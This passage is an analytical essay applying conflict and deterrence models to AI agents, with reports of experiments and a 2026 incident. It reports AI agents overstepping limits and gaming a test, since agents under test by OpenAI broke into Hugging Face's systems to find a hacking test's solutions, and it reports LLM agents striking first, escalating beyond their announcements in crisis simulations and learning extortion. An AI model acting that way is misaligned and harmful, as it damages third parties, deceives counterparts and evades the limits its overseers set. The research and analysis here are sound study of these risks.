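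With small private errors, only one outcome remains. An agent that reads θ as below 0 stays out whatever the other does, and one that reads it as above 1 joins whatever the other does. Agents with readings just above 0 also stay out, because they fear that the other's reading is below 0. That gives agents with slightly higher readings a reason to stay out too, and so on upward. The same reasoning works downward from 1, with agents just below 1 joining because the other's reading may be above 1. The two chains of reasoning meet at 1/2, where an agent that sees an even chance of the other joining is indifferent. Agents with readings above 1/2 therefore join, and those with readings below it stay out.

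The conflict game has only the cautious half of this process. When the payoff from peace is very low, attacking is best whatever the opponent does. But peace is never the best response to an attacker, because S is always below W, so confidence cannot start to build. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium even when V − F exceeds W − S, and passing the test makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

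The fear also requires some chance of a period so bad that an agent would strike even a peaceful opponent. Chassang and Padro i Miquel ensure this by assuming that the payoff from peace can take any value. If it were common knowledge that the payoff never fell below −1, it would be an equilibrium for the agents to ignore their readings and stay peaceful in every period. Bad periods can start the fear even if they are extremely rare, provided the errors in the readings are small enough by comparison.

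### Light, medium and heavy weapons

Under common knowledge, arming both sides equally always makes peace easier to sustain because it lowers F, the payoff from a surprise attack, which is the only war payoff that matters. Under strategic risk, peace requires F + W − S to be less than V. Weapons reduce all three war payoffs, but reducing S, the victim's payoff, makes this condition harder to meet. New weapons therefore make war more likely if they reduce S by more than they reduce F and W combined.

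The following numbers are illustrative and keep V at 10. The medium level is the base game.

| Weapons | F | W | S | V − F | W − S | Tolerated doubt | Peace under strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9 | 6.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | possible |
| Medium | 8 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | breaks down |
| Heavy | 2 | −5 | −10 | 8 | 5 | 0.62 | possible |

With common knowledge, peace is possible at every weapon level, and its advantage over a first strike grows from 1 with light weapons to 2 with medium and 8 with heavy. Under strategic risk, medium weapons are the most dangerous, because moving from light to medium raises the loss from striking a peaceful agent by 1 but the gain from pre-empting an attacker by 2.5. Heavy weapons make being caught unprepared even worse, but they also make a first strike so destructive for the striker that the agents can tolerate a good deal of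 doubt.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove a more general result of this kind: peace under strategic risk is easiest to sustain with unlimited weapons if they minimize the pre-emptive incentive, which is plausible when a war would destroy everything no matter who began it. At intermediate levels of weapons, they expect peace to be harder to sustain if the damage rises steeply around a certain level, because a surprise attack can push the victim's losses past that level while the attacker's stay below it.

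The paper offers this as a reason why nuclear weapons seem to have prevented direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic rifles fuel civil wars in Africa. The model fits both cases, but the paper doesn't test it on data, and the two settings differ in many other ways.

Under this condition, making a surprise attack less harmful to its victim may also help keep the peace, even though it looks useless under common knowledge. If S in the base game rose from 0 to 1.5 and nothing else changed, W − S would fall to 1.5 and peace would pass the test. Backups or spare computing capacity might do this for software agents, but they would have to protect an agent caught by surprise more than one already fighting, since raising W and S equally leaves the difference unchanged.

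### Unequal strength

When the agents differ, Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition multiplies their incentives:

(V − F₁)(V − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂),

where both factors on the left must be positive. This is the same as requiring the two tolerated doubts to add up to more than 1. The agents may now use slightly different cutoffs. If A, at its cutoff, gives probability 0.3 to an attack by B, then B, at its own cutoff, gives probability 0.7 to an attack by A. One agent can therefore be very nervous as long as the other is calm enough to make up for it.

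Inequality in strength between agents can only make peace harder to keep under common knowledge, because it increases what the stronger agent would gain from a surprise attack. But it can help keep the peace under strategic risk, because it may reduce both agents' incentives to strike pre-emptively. The stronger agent has little to fear from being struck first, and the weaker one would do almost as badly in a war it started as in one it didn't.

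Suppose one agent in the base game grows stronger, so that its payoffs become F = 9, W = 7 and S = 6, while the other's fall to F = 3, W = −0.5 and S = −1. The stronger agent's tolerated doubt is then 0.5 and the weaker one's is about 0.93. The sum is 1.43, so peace is possible, whereas the sum was only 0.8 in the base game, where the agents were equally armed.

This benefit is limited, because the stronger agent attacks if its F rises above 10, no matter how calm the other is. The weaker agent must stay strong enough that attacking it is not worthwhile, so the result does not support giving one agent a monopoly of force.

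### Expected intervention

Under common knowledge, a third party that ends wars helps keep the peace only if it steps in immediately. Suppose it arrives after some fighting and imposes a settlement that gives each agent a fixed payoff per period, no higher than under the original peace. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that any such delay makes peace harder to sustain than if nobody were ever going to intervene, because an attacker gains from surprise and then avoids most of the war that was supposed to deter it.

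Under strategic risk, the settlement also has an opposing effect, because it rescues the victim and so reduces the need to strike first. Which effect is larger depends on how the victim's losses are spread over time.

The base game's totals of 8, 3 and 0 can come from different payoffs per period. In the version given earlier, the attacker gets 5.3 and the victim −2.7 in the first period, and each gets 0.3 per period after that. If the third party imposes a settlement worth 0.6 per period from the second period on, the settlement is worth a total of 5.4 at the start of the war. A surprise attack is then worth 5.3 + 5.4 = 10.7. Peace is worth less than this, so the promise of intervention destroys peace even under common knowledge.

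Suppose instead that the attacker gets 3.5 in the first period and 0.5 in each later period, agents that attack simultaneously get 0.3 in every period, and the victim gets 0 in every period. The totals are again 8, 3 and 0, respectively. With the same settlement, F becomes 8.9, W 5.7 and S 5.4. Striking a peaceful agent is more tempting than before, but the pre-emptive incentive has dropped from 3 to 0.3, and peace now passes the test it previously failed.

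A delayed intervention is therefore most useful when a surprise attack leaves the victim at a lasting disadvantage, and harmful when the victim can soon fight back on equal terms. The intervention here only stops the fighting. A third party that also punished the attacker would lower F as well, but it would have to know which agent attacked.

### When one side's aggression restrains the other

In the base game, an agent is more inclined to attack when it thinks the other is more likely to attack. Economists call such actions *strategic complements*. In other conflicts, an agent is more inclined to hold back when it expects aggression, and the actions are *strategic substitutes*. The usual example is the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each would rather swerve than crash.

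Baliga and Sjöström work out when each pattern applies in a dispute over territory. Two players each hold part of the land, and each can challenge the other by claiming more. Making a challenge brings the challenger a loss, and only the challenger knows its size. If both challenge, they go to war. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, and the challenger may have an advantage from moving first.

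Challenges are substitutes if moving first brings no military advantage. They are also substitutes if war does enough harm, because a player then wants above all to avoid challenging someone who is doing the same. They are complements if war does little harm and moving first helps a lot, provided players mind losing their own land more than they value gaining the same amount from the other. If players would rather gamble on winning everything, challenges are always substitutes.

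For example, suppose two equally strong players each hold half the land and value any share at its square root, so all the land is worth 1 and half is worth about 0.71. Challenges are substitutes whenever the damage from war is more than about 0.21 for each player. If the damage is 0.1, challenges are complements only when moving first raises a player's chance of winning from 50 percent to at least about 79 percent.

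The option to concede explains much of the difference from the base game. A player facing a claim can avoid war by giving up land, but a player that has suffered a surprise attack is already at war. Baliga and Sjöström note that if their players feared surprise attacks that automatically led to war, challenges could be complements even when war was very damaging. An AI agent that threatens to outbid a rival for computing power unless the rival withdraws may face something like the territorial dispute, while one that can delete the rival's files without warning is closer to the base game.

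Making war more costly can also backfire in the territorial dispute, though for a reason other than fear. Players concede more to avoid a costlier war, which makes challenges more profitable. If moving first adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning, war between equal players becomes more likely as its cost rises, up to a cost of 0.3. Beyond that point, a challenged player already gives up everything, so higher costs can only discourage challenges.

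Reassuring the other side makes it less aggressive when actions are complements, but when they are substitutes, an agent that looks harmless invites a challenge. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that messages from hawkish third parties could set off spirals of fear if actions were complements, but not if they were substitutes. With substitutes, dovish third parties could prevent conflict by persuading one side to back down.

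### How far the result can be trusted

The condition V − F > W − S depends on a particular kind of small error. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that other errors, equally small by one reasonable measure, can lead to other outcomes. Their theorem concerns *rationalizable* actions, which are best replies to some belief about what the other agent will do, where the other's expected actions must also be best replies to some belief, and so on. When an agent has several rationalizable actions, a slight change in the agents' beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable action. The change is slight in the sense that each agent's beliefs about the payoffs, about the other's beliefs, and so on hardly change up to any chosen finite level, though beliefs at higher levels may change completely.

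Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with a reversed version of the electronic mail game. Applied to the base game, suppose there is a 50% chance that an outside enforcer is watching. If so, striking leaves an agent at least 2 worse off than staying peaceful, whatever the other does. Only A learns whether the enforcer is there. If it isn't, the base game's payoffs apply, and the agents' systems automatically exchange messages confirming the enforcer's absence until a message is lost. Each message has a 50% chance of being lost.

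If B has heard nothing, it assigns probability 2/3 to the enforcer being present, and stays peaceful. If A knows there is no enforcer but has no confirmation from B, it assigns probability 2/3 to B having heard nothing and therefore staying peaceful. This is more than the 0.6 that A requires, so A stays peaceful too. The same argument applies after any number of messages, so the agents keep the peace even after confirming to each other many times that there is no enforcer. The payoffs are the same ones that led to war when the agents' readings of the value of peace differed slightly.

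Public information can have a similar effect. In an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, which Weinstein and Yildiz also discuss, the agents in the joint venture have a public forecast of θ as well as their private readings. As the private errors shrink, θ also varies less around the forecast. The cutoff for joining then moves away from 1/2. It can be close to 0 if the forecast is very good and close to 1 if it is very bad, even though each agent's own reading is far more accurate than the forecast. An agent with a poor reading and a good forecast expects the other's reading to be better than its own. Chassang and Padro i Miquel avoid this effect by letting the private errors vanish before the variation in the value of peace does.

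Repeating the game doesn't narrow the predictions to one. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2013) extend their argument to the outcomes that the folk theorem covers. If players are sufficiently patient, a small change in beliefs can make practically any of those outcomes the only rationalizable one, even if the discount factor and the fact that the game repeats remain common knowledge. This includes the arrangement in which A strikes B every tenth period and B doesn't retaliate.

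There are two reasons not to discard risk dominance altogether. First, in the example with the enforcer, the base game's payoffs applied only half the time. Second, Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that Atsushi Kajii and Morris reach a different conclusion by requiring the intended payoffs to be very likely from the start. Under that requirement, small changes can force the agents into the risk-dominant action but not into the other one. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many real situations have no earlier stage at which everyone agreed on the probabilities. This may well be true of agents from different developers.

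The theorem also requires that each action could be the best one regardless of what the other agent does. Penta (2013) argues that this requirement often makes the test too demanding, because it drops every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs. The requirement matters here because if it is common knowledge that S is below W, attacking an attacker is always a best reply, so attack is always rationalizable and no change in beliefs can make peace the only choice. The example with the enforcer worked because the agents could not rule out a situation in which striking was a mistake even against an attacker. A remote possibility of outside punishment can therefore spread confidence between agents, just as a remote possibility that peace is worthless can spread fear.

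As in the electronic mail game, both kinds of spreading require agents that reason many steps ahead. With errors of up to 0.01, the cutoff takes at least a hundred steps to rise from −1 to the usual payoff of 1. The LLM agents that described a first strike as a precaution in Chupilkin's experiments may have been reacting to a simpler fear, such as that of meeting a bad type, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky.

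The model is too optimistic about what agents know of each other. They don't know each other's readings, but Chassang and Padro i Miquel point out that their strategies are common knowledge in equilibrium. A knows B's exact cutoff and is unsure only which side of it B's reading falls on. Agents that don't know each other's norms have a further reason for doubt, because the other may consider an attack permissible even when peace is valuable.

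Suppose an agent assigns probability r to the other agent following a norm that permits an immediate attack, and one quiet period would show whether it does. At the cutoff, the agent's total doubt is then r + (1 − r)/2 instead of one half. With the light weapons in the table, the agent tolerates a doubt of 0.67, but peace can survive only if r is at most about 0.33. With the heavy weapons, r can be at most about 0.23.

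## How AI agents behave when attacking first pays

In experiments, LLM agents often attack at the first opportunity. It is hard to tell whether they do so out of temptation (measured by the predatory incentive) or fear (measured by the pre-emptive incentive).

### A game that ends with the first attack

Chupilkin tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, agents running on the same model chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Each model played 20 games under each of four conditions, for 320 games in total.

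The prompt gave Chupilkin's agents a ranking of the outcomes but no numbers. Attacking a peaceful opponent was best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while peaceful. The base game's single-period payoffs (5.3, 1, 0.3 and −2.7) have the same order. With only a ranking, the agents had to guess whether a long peace was worth more than one successful strike. In the base game, a long peace is worth 10 and a successful strike is worth 8.

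In the baseline, two agents played without knowing how many periods there would be, and the program stopped after ten. Each of the other conditions made one change, which was to add a third agent, tell the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let them post public messages. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war. Some of the figures for single models are calculated from the differences that Chupilkin reports.

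| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known last period | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period, before either agent had done anything, so the attackers were acting on the rules and a guess about the other agent. Sonnet never attacked in the baseline, but about two-thirds of the agents running on the other three models did. An agent facing one of those three models would have been right to expect an attack. With the base game's tolerated doubt of 0.4, an agent should attack an opponent that is this likely to attack.

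In 25 of these wars, only one agent attacked. Both agents ran on the same model and had read the same rules, so agents that share a model do not always make the same choice.

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if each agent is no more likely to attack, because a single attack is enough to start a war. If each agent had attacked at its model's baseline rate, independently of the others, about 71 percent of the three-agent games would have ended in war. In fact, 81.3 percent did, and most of the difference comes from Sonnet.

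When the agents knew which period was the last, every game ended in war, as backward induction predicts. Some agents wrote out the argument step by step. But in 20 of the 80 games peace lasted past the first period, which full backward induction rules out. Sonnet had kept the peace in every baseline game, so its restraint seems to have depended heavily on not knowing when the game would end.

Fewer wars occurred when agents could send public messages, but the content of the messages may have made little difference. According to Chupilkin's description of the design, agents could read a message only from the following period on, yet the number of first-period wars still fell from 51 to 33. Perhaps the prospect of talking made peace look more achievable, or perhaps the changed prompt altered how the models understood the game. After a peaceful first period, peace was about as durable without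 messages as with them. War broke out later in one of 29 such baseline games and in one of 47 with messages.

### The reasons the agents wrote

Each agent also wrote a private explanation of its choice. GPT-5 argued in one game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". An agent that looks only at the worst possible outcome will attack no matter how unlikely the other is to attack, so its tolerated doubt is zero. In a three-agent game, GPT-5 added that attacking would also give it the best outcome if the others did nothing. It thus cited both fear and temptation, but not the value of later peace. Sonnet wrote that a single gain was not worth losing a continuing series of good outcomes.

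Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases. In the baseline, 27.9 percent were precautionary and 50.8 percent expressed hope of cooperation over an unknown number of periods. These percentages are weak evidence of why agents attacked, because two agents produce twenty explanations if they keep the peace for ten periods but only two if war starts in the first. If each choice came with one explanation, the baseline produced about 670, of which about 186 were precautionary and only 79 accompanied an attack. More than half of the precautionary explanations must then have accompanied a choice not to attack.

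When agents could exchange messages, GPT-5 sometimes proposed that an agent planning to attack should announce it one period in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. About 29 percent of GPT-5's messages proposed procedures of this kind, and about 49 percent openly argued for attack. The proposed rule resembles a norm but lacks a punishment, because an unannounced attack would have ended the game before the victim could respond.

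Throughout the experiment, no victim could retaliate in a later period, so an attacker lost only the future peace, whose value the agents had to guess. All agents received the same rules, although the baseline prompt did not tell them that the others had read the same rules. The wars therefore came from fear or temptation among agents who did not have to wonder whether the other followed a different norm.

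### Threats and reputations in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave agents many turns to retaliate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each agent forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each agent could see what the other had announced and done over the previous five turns, and serious betrayals stayed on the record for longer.

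Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions, including warnings as well as strikes, and found that the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 25 percent of cases. Opponents did the same after 27 percent of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that".

Payne concludes that threats provoked opponents more often than they made them comply, but the count of explicit threats can't establish this. A threat meant to stop an opponent from escalating has worked if the opponent stays where it is, but Payne groups those cases with the ones in which the opponent escalated. Measuring the effect of threats would also require knowing how often agents backed down without being threatened.

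The scoring also rewarded force. Territory shifted each turn towards the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was the other's loss, so the agents lacked the shared benefit from peace that makes restraint worthwhile in the base game. Still, it is surprising that no agent ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly.

A reputation for keeping one's word did not reliably deter attack. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements about 75 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Claude and 50 percent for Gemini. Yet GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models. It usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents concluded that they could safely escalate. As in the base game, an agent has an incentive to strike first if it expects the victim to return to peace, so a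 reputation for honesty protects an agent only if others also expect it to retaliate.

Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but its mid-level actions, which included the first nuclear ones, went further than announced in 70 percent of cases. Its opponents could see much of this record but, according to Payne, did not adapt to it.

Under a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently and won six of eight games. In two deadline games, Gemini took GPT-5.2's earlier unfulfilled threats as evidence that it would hold back again, just before GPT-5.2 escalated sharply. In both games, a random accident built into the simulation then turned GPT-5.2's move into all-out nuclear war. The deadline may not be the only cause of the change in behavior, because the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways. In one, the agents were told that whoever struck first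 would probably survive. But any agent could make Gemini's mistake if it judges a partner by its past restraint without knowing what that restraint depends on.

Outcomes also varied when both agents found each other credible. Two Claude agents with high mutual credibility used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. Two GPT-5.2 agents with similarly high credibility played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne reads the Claude game as evidence that credibility can speed up a conflict. That is possible, but these are single games set in different scenarios.

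### Fear and temptation in other tests

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six standard two-player games. Each scenario required a single decision, and each model usually played against itself. The models reached the best joint outcome in 61 percent of cases.

Two of these games help to distinguish defecting out of fear from defecting out of temptation. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by defecting, but in a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, so the main reason to defect is doubt that the other will. The base game is a stag hunt once the agents take the value of future peace into account. On average, the models cooperated successfully in 47 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57 percent of the stag hunts.

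GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score, 63 percent, but their results differ widely by game. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 18 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 85 percent of the stag hunts, so it seems to defect for gain more than for self-protection. GPT-5.2 had the opposite pattern, succeeding in 59 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 31 percent of the stag hunts. It may give more weight to avoiding the worst case than to a possible gain, though the two games also came with different stories.

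The stories matter a good deal. When Cobben and colleagues removed them from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 percent of the time. Chupilkin's prompt was similarly bare, so the same models might go to war less often if the prompt described a situation. But a story does not always encourage restraint, as Payne's crises show.

Cobben and colleagues also found that reassurance can backfire. They added a description of an exchange of messages or a binding contract to the prompts for the game of chicken. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. Mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts. Baliga and Sjöström's analysis predicts this pattern for strategic substitutes. The lower war rate in Chupilkin's games with messages therefore does not show that communication reduces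 conflict in general.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended actually using them in less than 2 percent of its answers.

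In Payne's simulation, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. The contrast is smaller than it looks because an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, almost half of 31-choice games would include one.

Many of the answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Deterrence can still work with some randomness if retaliation is likely enough. But a would-be attacker has to know how likely it is, and can't learn that from a single encounter.

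An agent may also need to know what role the other agent is playing. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But two agents can run on the same model and respond differently because their instructions differ, and an outsider may not see those instructions. The benchmark doesn't test how an opponent would deal with this uncertainty, because each prompt is a single multiple-choice question and nobody responds to the answer.

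### Agents that learn to retaliate

None of these experiments trained the agents on the games they played, but an agent can also learn when to retaliate by playing many games and shifting towards the actions that give the highest payoff. In the base game, a simple learner that treats the other agent's behaviour as fixed soon learns to attack, because attacking gives a higher payoff in any single period. This helps explain the mutual defection that Conitzer and Oesterheld reported among standard learning algorithms.

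An agent does better if it considers how its own actions will change what the other agent learns. This is called *opponent shaping*. In the late 2010s, Jakob Foerster and colleagues developed an early method in which each agent anticipated the other's next learning step. Pairs of these agents learned to reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

An agent can also use opponent shaping for extortion. Suppose two agents are so patient that only their average payoffs matter. One strikes in every sixth period and responds to any resistance with permanent war. If the other does not resist, it averages 0.38 per period, slightly more than the 0.3 it would get from war. An agent that adapts well will therefore submit, and the extortioner will average 1.72 instead of the 1 from peace.

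Researchers at Google reported in 2026 that vulnerability to extortion can lead to mutual cooperation. They trained agents against a varied set of co-players, which taught each agent to adapt to whomever it met. An agent that adapts can be extorted, so the others have a reason to learn extortion. When two agents that had learned both to adapt and to extort met in training, each pressured the other to cooperate and gave way under pressure, and both ended up cooperating. The agents did not need to be given a norm or a concern for each other's welfare. However, the payoffs alone do not guarantee cooperation, because two extortioners that both refuse to give way remain in conflict.

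Whether the lesson carries over to unfamiliar partners depends on which partners the agent trained with. Suppose some of them submit to the extortioner that strikes every sixth period, and the rest respond with permanent war. Extortion then has a higher payoff than peace if more than about half of them submit. An agent trained with partners that mostly submit will keep trying to extort, and will end up in permanent war when it meets agents that never submit. An agent trained only with partners that fight back may never have learned to extort, but it also hasn't learned how to respond to extortion.

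Untrained LLM agents already have some trouble with unfamiliar partners. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models instead of copies of the same one, the rate of best joint outcomes fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. Each agent in those games made one choice and never met its partner again. A partner that learns from repeated play could discover which agents fail to retaliate and exploit them much more.

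## Not knowing who attacked or who else is present

An agent can retaliate only if it knows who attacked. In the models and experiments described so far, the agents mostly knew who they were facing. On a large network, the victim may have only partial evidence of who was responsible, and an agent that expects someone else to be blamed has less reason not to attack.

### Several suspects and one victim

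*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets a chance to attack. The defender then receives noisy evidence about whether anyone attacked and who it was, and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. It gains by retaliating against the guilty agent and loses by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of an agent's guilt. The evidence can mislead the defender in three ways: it may see an attack where there was none (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure), or blame the wrong agent (misidentification).

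In the base game, an agent broke even on attacking when the chance of retaliation was about 68 percent. Here an innocent agent may suffer retaliation by mistake, so the decision depends on how much attacking raises that chance. An agent with the base game's payoffs attacks if the increase is less than about 68 percentage points.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to get a chance to attack C. If one attacks, the evidence points to the attacker 80 percent of the time and to the other agent 20 percent of the time. There are no false alarms. On 20 percent of its chances, each agent has so much to gain from attacking that nothing would deter it. Otherwise, it has the base game's payoffs. C retaliates only if it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked.

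If A and B attack only on those 20 percent of chances, and C finds evidence against B, the probability that B is guilty is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.8.

That is enough for C to retaliate. If B attacked, it would then face retaliation 80 percent of the time, so B does not attack whenever it has the base game's payoffs. The same goes for A.

Now suppose A becomes more aggressive and attacks on 60 percent of its chances. The same evidence against B gives

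(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.57.

C no longer dares to retaliate against B, so B can attack freely. As B attacks more often, C becomes more suspicious of it again. B's attack rate stops rising when it attacks on 45 percent of its chances. At that point, when the evidence points to B, C is exactly 75 percent sure that B attacked and retaliates about 85 percent of the time, which leaves B indifferent between attacking and holding back. B's attack rate has more than doubled, although its payoffs have not changed. B's additional attacks also make C less sure of A's guilt. When the evidence points to A, C's confidence that A attacked falls from 92 to 84 percent, which is still enough for C to retaliate.

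Baliga and colleagues prove that this happens in general: if one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and some may attack more. They also prove that their model has only one equilibrium, whereas the base game has a peaceful one and a violent one. Suspicion depends on how often each agent attacks compared with the others. If A and B both attacked at every chance, C would again be 80 percent sure that the agent the evidence pointed to had attacked, and would retaliate.

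A defender therefore makes a mistake if it watches only its worst enemy. If defender C blamed its worst enemy, A, for every attack, B could attack without risking retaliation. For this reason, Baliga and colleagues criticise the 2018 American cyber strategy for focusing on China and Russia.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Fewer false alarms always help, because each alarm becomes more convincing and an agent's own conduct makes more difference to whether it suffers retaliation. Noticing more attacks also helps if the defender always correctly identifies who carried out the newly noticed ones, or if noticing an attack and identifying the attacker are independent processes.

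More surprisingly, noticing fewer attacks can improve deterrence. In the example, one in five of A's attacks looks like B's work. If C missed these attacks altogether, any evidence against B would be conclusive, so C would always act on it, and B would go back to attacking on 20 percent of its chances. C would deter A as well as before, because it never retaliates against A for attacks that look like B's.

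The reverse change can greatly increase attacks. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, one agent attacks at 80 percent of its chances and a second at 50 percent. The defender misses a third of the first agent's attacks. It then learns to notice all of them, but the newly noticed ones look like the second agent's. Evidence against the second agent is now too weak to act on, so that agent attacks at every chance. Its extra attacks make evidence against the first agent too weak as well. In the new equilibrium, both agents always attack and the defender never retaliates, although it misses fewer attacks than before.

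Conclusive evidence can also lead to more attacks, even with a single suspect. Suppose an alarm goes off after 75 percent of attacks and in 25 percent of cases where nobody attacked, and the defender retaliates if it is at least 50 percent sure that the agent attacked. With the payoffs in Baliga and colleagues' example, the agent attacks a quarter of the time. Now suppose the defender can also detect a trace that only this agent leaves, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the trace is then more likely to be false, so the defender retaliates less often in response to it. The trace is too rare to deter attacks by itself, and the attack rate rises to a third.

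These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. If the defender improved its evidence secretly, it could only benefit, because it would retaliate more accurately and the attackers would behave as before.

Attackers may also plant false evidence. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal, an impersonator prefers to imitate agents that are aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to notice and identify. Evidence against such an agent is convincing, so it draws suspicion away from the impersonator. They cite American officials' claim that Russian military intelligence made its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean.

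### Committing to retaliation in advance

A victim that decides whether to retaliate only after an attack weighs the benefit of hitting the right agent against the risk of hitting the wrong one. It ignores the deterrent effect of a reliable threat, because the attack has already happened. Baliga and colleagues show that a defender does better if it can commit to a retaliation policy beforehand. Compared with having no commitment, no attacker attacks more often, and each faces at least as much retaliation after at least one kind of evidence.

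But the best policy may be to retaliate less after weak evidence. In an example with one possible attacker, a defender that decides after seeing the evidence retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is moderate or strong. If it instead commits in advance, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence, and the overall chance of an attack falls from one half to one quarter. Because attacks are rarer, moderate evidence is more likely to be a false alarm, and retaliating would do more harm than good.

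In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga compares deciding whether to retaliate to applying a standard of proof. A victim should respond forcefully when the evidence meets the standard and may do better to hold back when it doesn't, since others can exploit a policy of retaliating on any sign of an attack. Extra threats should target the agents whose behaviour they would change most, which are those whose attacks are easy to trace or who are close to undecided about attacking. These may not be the most aggressive agents.

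The weapons available to the victim also affect deterrence. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a victim unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the milder weapon where it would otherwise have used the stronger one. The calculation leaves out some dangers of very destructive weapons, such as making their use seem normal.

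Commitment might be easier for AI agents than for governments if other agents could inspect the rule an agent will follow. But the model assumes that a victim that is sure who attacked it always gains by retaliating, and that an innocent agent hit by mistake does not hit back. Baliga and colleagues suggest that mistaken retaliation might spread through the whole group if agents could be both attackers and victims. It might also stop early, because an innocent agent that doesn't know who hit it may not respond.

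### When attribution comes late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but not which language model the agents ran on. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July. The next day it concluded that this activity was probably connected with the attack and informed Hugging Face. It made its role public on 21 July (OpenAI 2026).

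By OpenAI's account, the agents were trying to find the solutions to a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face repaired its systems and reported the attack to the police. Although the incident did not involve agents deterring one another, it is relevant because a capable victim could not name its attacker for a week after the attack ended, and then learned the name from the company that ran the attacking agents.

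A delay of this kind weakens deterrence even if the victim is certain to find the culprit in the end. Suppose an agent in the base game strikes once and then behaves peacefully, and the victim keeps the peace for k periods before it identifies the attacker and starts a permanent war. The attacker's total is

14.3 − 6.3 × 0.9^k.

Here an unanswered strike is worth 14.3, and an immediate war would reduce that by 6.3, to 8, as before. With three quiet periods before the war, the strike is worth 9.7, still less than the 10 from lasting peace, but with four it is worth 10.2. The threat of certain retaliation therefore no longer deters a strike if the victim needs more than three quiet periods to find out who struck it.

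A week's delay weakens the threat of retaliation more when the attacker expects to have something to lose for only a short time. The delay matters little to a company that plans to stay in business for years, but an agent that exists only until it finishes a task may be gone before the victim identifies it. In the July attack, according to Hugging Face, the agents worked from a large number of short-lived computing environments.

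### Agents missing from the list

So far the victim has had a complete list of suspects. Even a slight chance that the list is incomplete can be enough to prevent retaliation. In the earlier example, A and B each attack on 20 percent of their chances. Suppose an unknown agent gets as many chances as they do, and its attacks are equally likely to look like A's or B's. If it attacks on more than about 2.7 percent of its chances, evidence pointing to A or B leaves C less than 75 percent confident that the agent it points to was the attacker, so C stops retaliating.

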